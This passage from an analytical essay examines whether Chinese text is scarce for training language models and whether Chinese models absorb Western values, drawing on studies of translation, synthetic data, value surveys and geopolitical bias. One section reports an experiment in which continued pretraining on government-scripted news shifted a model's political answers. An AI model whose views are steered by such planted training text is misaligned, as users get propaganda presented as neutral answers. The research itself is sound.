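Machine translation could supply much more text. For *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025), Wang, Lu and colleagues translated about 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus of educational web pages, into nine languages. Their small translation model handled one sentence at a time and took no more than a week per language on a single chip. The resulting corpus, TransWebEdu, has 1.7 trillion tokens, including the English originals.

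They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on it and compared the model with others of roughly similar size. Across the nine languages, it averaged 43.8% on tests of reasoning and understanding. Qwen2.5, which had trained on more than ten times as much text, averaged 42.3%, and Gemma, a Google model twice as large, also averaged 43.8%.

None of the nine languages was Chinese. The model did best in Swahili and Welsh, which have very little text, but in French and Spanish it scored about three points below Qwen2.5. Chinese is much closer to French than to Welsh in how much text it has, so translated text would probably add less to a Chinese model than the headline result suggests.

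Many of the tests were also translations or adaptations of English ones. They check whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a story, for example, and not whether it knows how a Chinese pension works. Translation cannot supply facts that no English author wrote down. A system that works sentence by sentence is also likely to miss idioms, jokes and tone that depend on context. (Whether it brings foreign values with it is a separate objection.)

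Translation could still be a substantial source of general knowledge. FineWeb-Edu has about 1.3 trillion tokens, so a full Chinese translation would be roughly three times the size of OpenCSG's 420-billion-token dataset.

### Reading the same text again

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. The classic study is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff and colleagues found that repetition helps, but by less each time. Longpre and colleagues describe the effect with this formula:

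effective tokens = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(E − 1))) / λ]

U is the number of unique tokens, E is the number of passes, and λ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. The text is never worth more than U × (1 + 1/λ) unique tokens, however many passes a developer makes. Drawing on the 2023 study, Villalobos and colleagues put the maximum gain at between 3 and 15 times. Under the formula, four passes over a text would then be worth between 2.6 and 3.7 times as much as one.

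The 300-trillion-token estimate already includes the gain from repeating text, so applying that gain to the Chinese figures would count it twice. Villalobos and colleagues say repetition expanded their estimate two- to fivefold. Without it, the 14.4 trillion Chinese tokens come to between 2.9 and 7.2 trillion tokens of unique text.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one, get more out of limited data, so they may stretch the supply of text further. But training on the same text more times can't teach a model something the text leaves out.

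How often developers repeat text also suggests whether they are short of it. The *Various Lengths* team trained on its books about 2.5 times and its encyclopedias 1.5 times, but its web pages only once. In the corpus with four times as much English as Chinese, 93% of documents were never repeated. Those teams wanted more books, but they don't seem to have been short of ordinary text in 2024. Both corpora were much smaller than Qwen3's, however. Longpre and colleagues also group Chinese with English and French as languages so plentiful that it is expensive to train on all the text even once. In their experiments, the languages hurt by heavy repetition were Hindi and Swahili.

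### Rewriting text, or having a model write it

In 2024 Fu and colleagues wrote that synthetic data was still a small part of pretraining, and warned that too much of it could distort what a model learns about the world. A year later, Alibaba's Qwen3 team used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code.

The team also used one model to extract text from huge numbers of PDF-like documents and another to clean it up, which produced trillions more tokens. Unlike the synthetic textbooks, this text came from real documents that a web crawler would have struggled to use. Part of any shortage of text exists because documents aren't machine-readable, and that part is shrinking.

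Other developers have relied on synthetic data at least as heavily. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mix with more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion came from rephrasing web text, and about 1 trillion were multilingual. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes synthetic data as the core of the later training that teaches models such as Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as agents. Synthetic data on this scale makes forecasts based only on human writing less informative.

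Villalobos and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Developers have since built large synthetic corpora, which suggests they now find it useful more widely. Local knowledge is still hard to synthesize. A model can rephrase an article about a county's dialect in ten ways, but only if it has the article. If it has read almost nothing on the subject, it is more likely to invent something plausible, and a developer can't check a claim about village customs by running code.

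### Are chips the tighter limit?

Chinese models show little sign that a text shortage is badly holding back their developers. DeepSeek-V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most of DeepSeek's own tests while using less than a tenth as many parameters for each token. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open-source models, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 as a teacher, having it write 170,520 office tasks and demonstrate how to solve them.

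These successes show that any shortage of Chinese text isn't severe enough to stop Chinese companies from building strong general models, though it could still make the models worse at specifically Chinese subjects. DeepSeek-V3's advantage was greatest in mathematics and code, where Chinese prose matters least.

Computing power is probably the more pressing limit. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that obtaining chips had been the only major constraint on scaling so far, and that leading laboratories spent far more on computing than on data. American export controls make chips harder for Chinese developers to get. Processing more text also takes more computing time. DeepSeek needed 180,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips for each trillion tokens, or almost 2.7 million hours for the whole corpus. A company that lacks the computing power to process more text gains little from finding it,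 unless the new text can replace worse text it already uses.

Chip controls could make a Chinese text shortage arrive sooner. A developer that runs out of text can keep improving for a while by training a larger model on the same corpus, but this takes more chips. If chips are short, a developer may prefer to train a smaller model on more text, because it is cheaper to run once it has users. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that moderate use of this strategy would move the date when text runs out from about 2028 to 2027.

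Chen (2026) reports in *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* that some analysts now see language data as a "more winnable" contest for China than advanced chips. In July 2026, the Communist Party newspaper Guangming Daily gave the subject a full page, calling for faster and better-coordinated work.

Chinese text can be scarce now and still give Chinese developers an advantage later. The government cannot quickly produce the most advanced chips, but it can publish court judgments, digitise old books and press companies to share what they hold. Foreign developers might never get some of that text. Having it would help Chinese developers build services that depend on knowledge of China, though it would not obviously help with mathematics or code. For now, much of the text is also closed to most Chinese developers.

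## Does reliance on English text give Chinese models Western values?

The scarcity thesis concerns what models learn from training text as well as how much text there is. Li and colleagues write, without citing an experiment, that models trained on English corpora inevitably fit mainstream Western values better. They fear that such models could become weapons for steering public opinion, and they want China to develop more text that reflects its own traditions and values.

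Fu and colleagues reject the claim about quantity but accept the one about values. They argue that a model tends to reproduce the attitudes of the people who wrote its training text, and that translation doesn't help because a well-translated essay still carries its author's outlook. They therefore see the real shortage as one of Chinese-values text (中式价值观语料), such as classical writing, e-books on traditional culture, and mainstream media articles that reflect local values.

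Li Dong (2024), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences library, argues in *Thoughts on Building a Chinese AI Corpus with Chinese Characteristics for the New Era* that corpora have an ideological character. Li Dong wants corpora to admit only text that meets political standards, and recommends sources such as Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. Li Dong worries mainly about foreign models, citing an estimate that models such as ChatGPT learned from text that was over 92.6% English and less than 0.1% Chinese, and fears that Chinese users will come to doubt their own culture. A better Chinese corpus would change foreign models only if their developers trained on it, so Li Dong proposes promoting it to them.

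China has since begun to do this. Pierson and Wang (2026) reported for the New York Times, in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory designed its free WanJuan collection to fit "mainstream Chinese values". WanJuan is also available in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese.

Pierson and Wang also describe a 2023 test of ChatGPT by the Beijing Institute of Technology. ChatGPT called Yao Ming the first Chinese woman to play professional basketball in the United States. The researchers also complained that it didn't refuse political questions about China. More Chinese text would probably fix the mistake about Yao Ming, but the second complaint is about how OpenAI trained ChatGPT to behave.

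### Three ways in

Western values could enter a Chinese model through the pretraining mix, through translated or synthetic text, or through post-training, and each route would need a different test.

To test the effect of the pretraining mix, researchers would train two models that differ only in their share of English text, give both the same post-training, and compare their answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *State media control influences large language models* that training many models from scratch on different mixes is prohibitively expensive. Researchers could test the effect of translated text by comparing a model trained on Chinese translations with one trained on Chinese originals about the same subjects, and that of synthetic text by training copies of one model on the output of different models. Testing post-training is much cheaper, because researchers can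 start from one pretrained model and vary only the post-training.

Most studies instead ask finished models questions. Their results reflect the combined effects of all three routes and China's content rules, which require developers to embed socialist values.

### Personal morals look American

The best evidence for Western values in Chinese models comes from *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), in which Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first was a 36-item questionnaire on moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The second was 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. They ran each survey 20 times per model in each condition, then compared the pattern of answers with that of about 1,000 people for the first survey and 5,000 for the second. Roughly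 half of these people were Chinese and half American.

All 20 models answered more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, the lean toward American answers was only about a tenth smaller in Chinese models than in American ones. On the moral questionnaire, a model's origin made no detectable difference. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, moved its answers only slightly closer to those of the Chinese respondents.

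A few subjects account for much of the tilt. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment. In the moral questionnaire, the difference came from items about care for others, which Americans and models rated unusually highly. (That questionnaire is a rather blunt tool for this purpose. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, although the models' tilt was much stronger.)

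These results match what the scarcity thesis predicts, but they don't fit its explanation very well. Chinese text almost certainly makes up a much larger share of the training data for Chinese models than for American ones. If the share of English text determined these values, the two groups should differ more than they do. Haslett and colleagues suspect that English training text is a cause, but they also suggest that developers everywhere train models to be harmless, which would raise the models' ratings on care.

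Other surveys give different results for particular models. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) used a survey based on the work of Geert Hofstede, who compared national cultures on traits such as acceptance of unequal power. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 gave answers close to American ones and did not match Chinese ones, even when prompted in Chinese or told to reflect Chinese culture. But the older GPT-4, an American model, gave answers closer to China's when asked in English, which is hard to explain by the language of its training text.

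*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also uses Hofstede's dimensions, but tests models on statements from debates. DeepSeek again looked partly American, with low acceptance of unequal power and the highest indulgence of any model tested. Qwen matched China on every dimension, but Haslett and colleagues had found two Qwen models closer to Americans. The choice of test matters, so a single survey can't establish what values a model has.

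### Politics looks Chinese

On political questions, Chinese models do not look very Western. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, which avoided asking the model for its own opinion. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably. Chinese models answering in Chinese described Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favorably.

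That comparison changes the developer and the language together. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, separate them, in a study they have since updated with newer models. They asked 11 models about seven disputes, in English and in Mandarin. They also put each statement in a reversed form, so that a model that simply agrees with everything scores zero. The scale runs from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US):

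| Subject | Five American models | Five Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 |
| Belt and Road Initiative | +0.23 | −0.72 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 |
| The dollar and BRICS | −1.02 | −1.16 |

The gap is widest on Taiwan, Xinjiang and the South China Sea, which are among the subjects on which the Chinese government is strictest. ByteDance's model gave neutral answers about 79% of the time on the South China Sea but 27% on trade. Reliance on English text would be unlikely to affect some subjects so much more than others, so post-training and content rules are a more plausible explanation.

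If so, the same Chinese model can give fairly American answers on divorce and answers fairly close to the official Chinese position on Taiwan. Developers have a strong legal reason to correct its answers on Taiwan and much less reason to correct those on divorce.

### The language of the question

Guey and colleagues found that all 11 models became more pro-China when asked in Mandarin. The average shift was 0.84 points, almost as large as the gap between American and Chinese models. Portuguese, included as a control, produced a shift of only 0.12. Each model has the same developer whatever the language, so the shift probably comes from the Chinese text the models were trained on, though post-training can also differ between languages.

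Waight and colleagues found the same pattern in American models. GPT-3.5 answered 70 political questions about China in both languages. Nine research assistants then compared the unlabelled answers after they had been translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time. With a model as the judge, the figure on the China questions was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

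ChatGPT tends to give a more favourable answer about the Communist Party when asked in Chinese than when asked in English, even though such models are supposedly trained on little Chinese text. This is hard to reconcile with Li Dong's argument about foreign models.

Evidence that language also changes a model's broader cultural outlook is weaker. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) report in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* that GPT put more weight on the group and on context when they used it in Chinese, and that Baidu's ERNIE showed similar tendencies. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* gives an example in which GPT preferred an insurance slogan about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English.

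In *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) tried to reproduce this with eight models. They used 30 to 60 items in each main experiment, whereas Lu and colleagues used 4 to 12 per task. Language had almost no overall effect, and the few models that responded to it in one task usually didn't in the next. Sun and Wang had to write new items because the originals weren't public, and they made the models justify their answers, which may have changed the results. Still, if the effect disappears with new questions, it is a poor basis for claims about a model's culture.

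### Training a model on state media

Waight and colleagues also come closest to a direct test of pretraining. They first searched for official text in the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus of web pages. They compared these documents with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, and counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with either collection.

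About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was much higher for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, reaching 24% for those about meetings of the party's Central Committee. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove this text just by blocking official domains. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion site, the rate was highest, at 2.1%, in the part of CulturaX taken from mC4, one of its five sources.

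Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the team gave the developers' models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases from ordinary Chinese web text. The models had probably seen the state media text in training.

The team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on government-scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media covering the same dates and subjects, and a third on random Chinese documents from CulturaX. They then gave every version the same kind of post-training in English, asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China, and compared the answers with those of the original model.

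All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to China's government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democratic country. The version trained on the same number of random web documents still answered yes.

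This is good evidence that pretraining text can change a model's political answers, and that English post-training doesn't necessarily remove the change. The same articles would probably have a smaller effect in a corpus of trillions of tokens, because the model was trained on them at the end of its pretraining and had little other Chinese text to balance them.

All three versions in the experiment were trained on Chinese text but gave quite different answers, so the language of the training text only partly explains a model's answers. Waight and colleagues found a related pattern in 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to give more favorable answers about the government in the local language than in English.

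Solomon Messing, one of the study's authors, repeated the tests on newer models. All still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Of nine models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, so whatever English text it was trained on has not given it Western views of the Chinese government.

### Thinking in English

A model that answers in Chinese may still do part of its processing in something closer to English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar examined models processing French, German, Dutch and Mandarin in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025). They used a technique that shows which word each layer of a model would produce if it had to answer then. For words that carry much of a sentence's meaning, the models first produced something close to the English word and then translated it.

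How much a model relies on English seems to depend on its training text. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) cites work in which Llama 2 relied on English internally, while a model trained on Japanese and English relied more on Japanese. Chinese models may also rely less on English. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026), Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 solved mathematics problems at least as well when reasoning in Chinese as in English.

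None of this work measures values. A model could represent filial duty in a form close to English words and still recommend that a son support his parents.

### Borrowed answers

Post-training can change a model's stated views quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained some copies of pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and others on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. They tracked the models' answers to 550 questions on 11 subjects, including immigration and abortion.

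With WildChat, both the American and Chinese models became much more neutral on immigration. In the smallest Llama model, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, the same model barely became more neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 15 points. Later training on human preferences usually changed less, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the pretraining, so they can't say how much it contributed.

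The WildChat result suggests how American habits could reach a Chinese model even if it were trained on no English web pages. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the output of GPT models, and Haslett and colleagues mention reports of DeepSeek identifying itself as GPT-4. Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst quoted by Pierson and Wang, says Chinese laboratories rely heavily on such copying, partly because they struggle to find enough useful data.

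If Lu is right, Chinese models get Western values from the American chatbots' answers that their developers copy, and a shortage of Chinese text contributes by encouraging that copying. More Chinese web text would make the models less Western only if it led developers to copy less, but they also copy because it is a cheap way to get a good model.

None of these experiments compares translated text with Chinese originals. Fu and colleagues' claim that translation imports values is plausible, especially for essays and fiction, but so far only reasoning supports it.

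### Can post-training supply missing culture?

Supporters of the scarcity thesis can reply that post-training changes a model's answers but can't add cultural knowledge that the model never learned. Fu and colleagues similarly say that later training for specialist industries works better if pretraining already covered the subject, but they don't test this for culture. Llama 3.1's low scores on Chinese exams and classical poetry show that a model can lack such knowledge after pretraining, but they don't show that post-training couldn't add it.

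Telling a model to answer as a Chinese person indirectly tests whether it has learned how Chinese people tend to answer. If it has, but answers like an American by default, the instruction should bring its answers closer to theirs. Haslett and colleagues saw little improvement, which may mean that the knowledge was missing. But in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 came acceptably close to Chinese answers with the right prompt, while DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek was probably trained on at least as much text about China as GPT-4o, so its post-training is a more likely obstacle than missing knowledge.

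Some researchers are writing down Chinese values as rules. In *CVC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) present more than 250,000 rules under 12 core and 50 derived values. On six sensitive themes, including surrogacy and suicide, seven widely used models preferred options generated from the rules in over 70.5% of cases. Five Chinese annotators agreed with the rules 87.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues take these results as a sign that the rules are both Chinese and universal. The results also suggest that existing models are not very far from the values in the rules, or that many of the rules are uncontroversial.

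### Whose values are in Chinese text?

Chinese text is a biased record of what Chinese people think. Fu and colleagues complain that the authorities rely too much on deleting content, which leaves little good text expressing Chinese values on the open web. Official media fill part of this gap, particularly on politics. Training a model on more of this text may bring it closer to the government's position but not to public opinion.

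The values the Party promotes and those the Chinese public holds can differ in unexpected places. In the World Values Survey, Chinese respondents found it more justifiable than Americans did to claim government benefits without being entitled to them. A model trained on Xuexi Qiangguo is unlikely to learn that view. Li Dong would presumably be satisfied with such a model, while Haslett and colleagues would score it as less like the Chinese public on that question.

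Ordinary conversation would be a better guide to how people in China actually think, but much of it is shut inside WeChat and Douyin.
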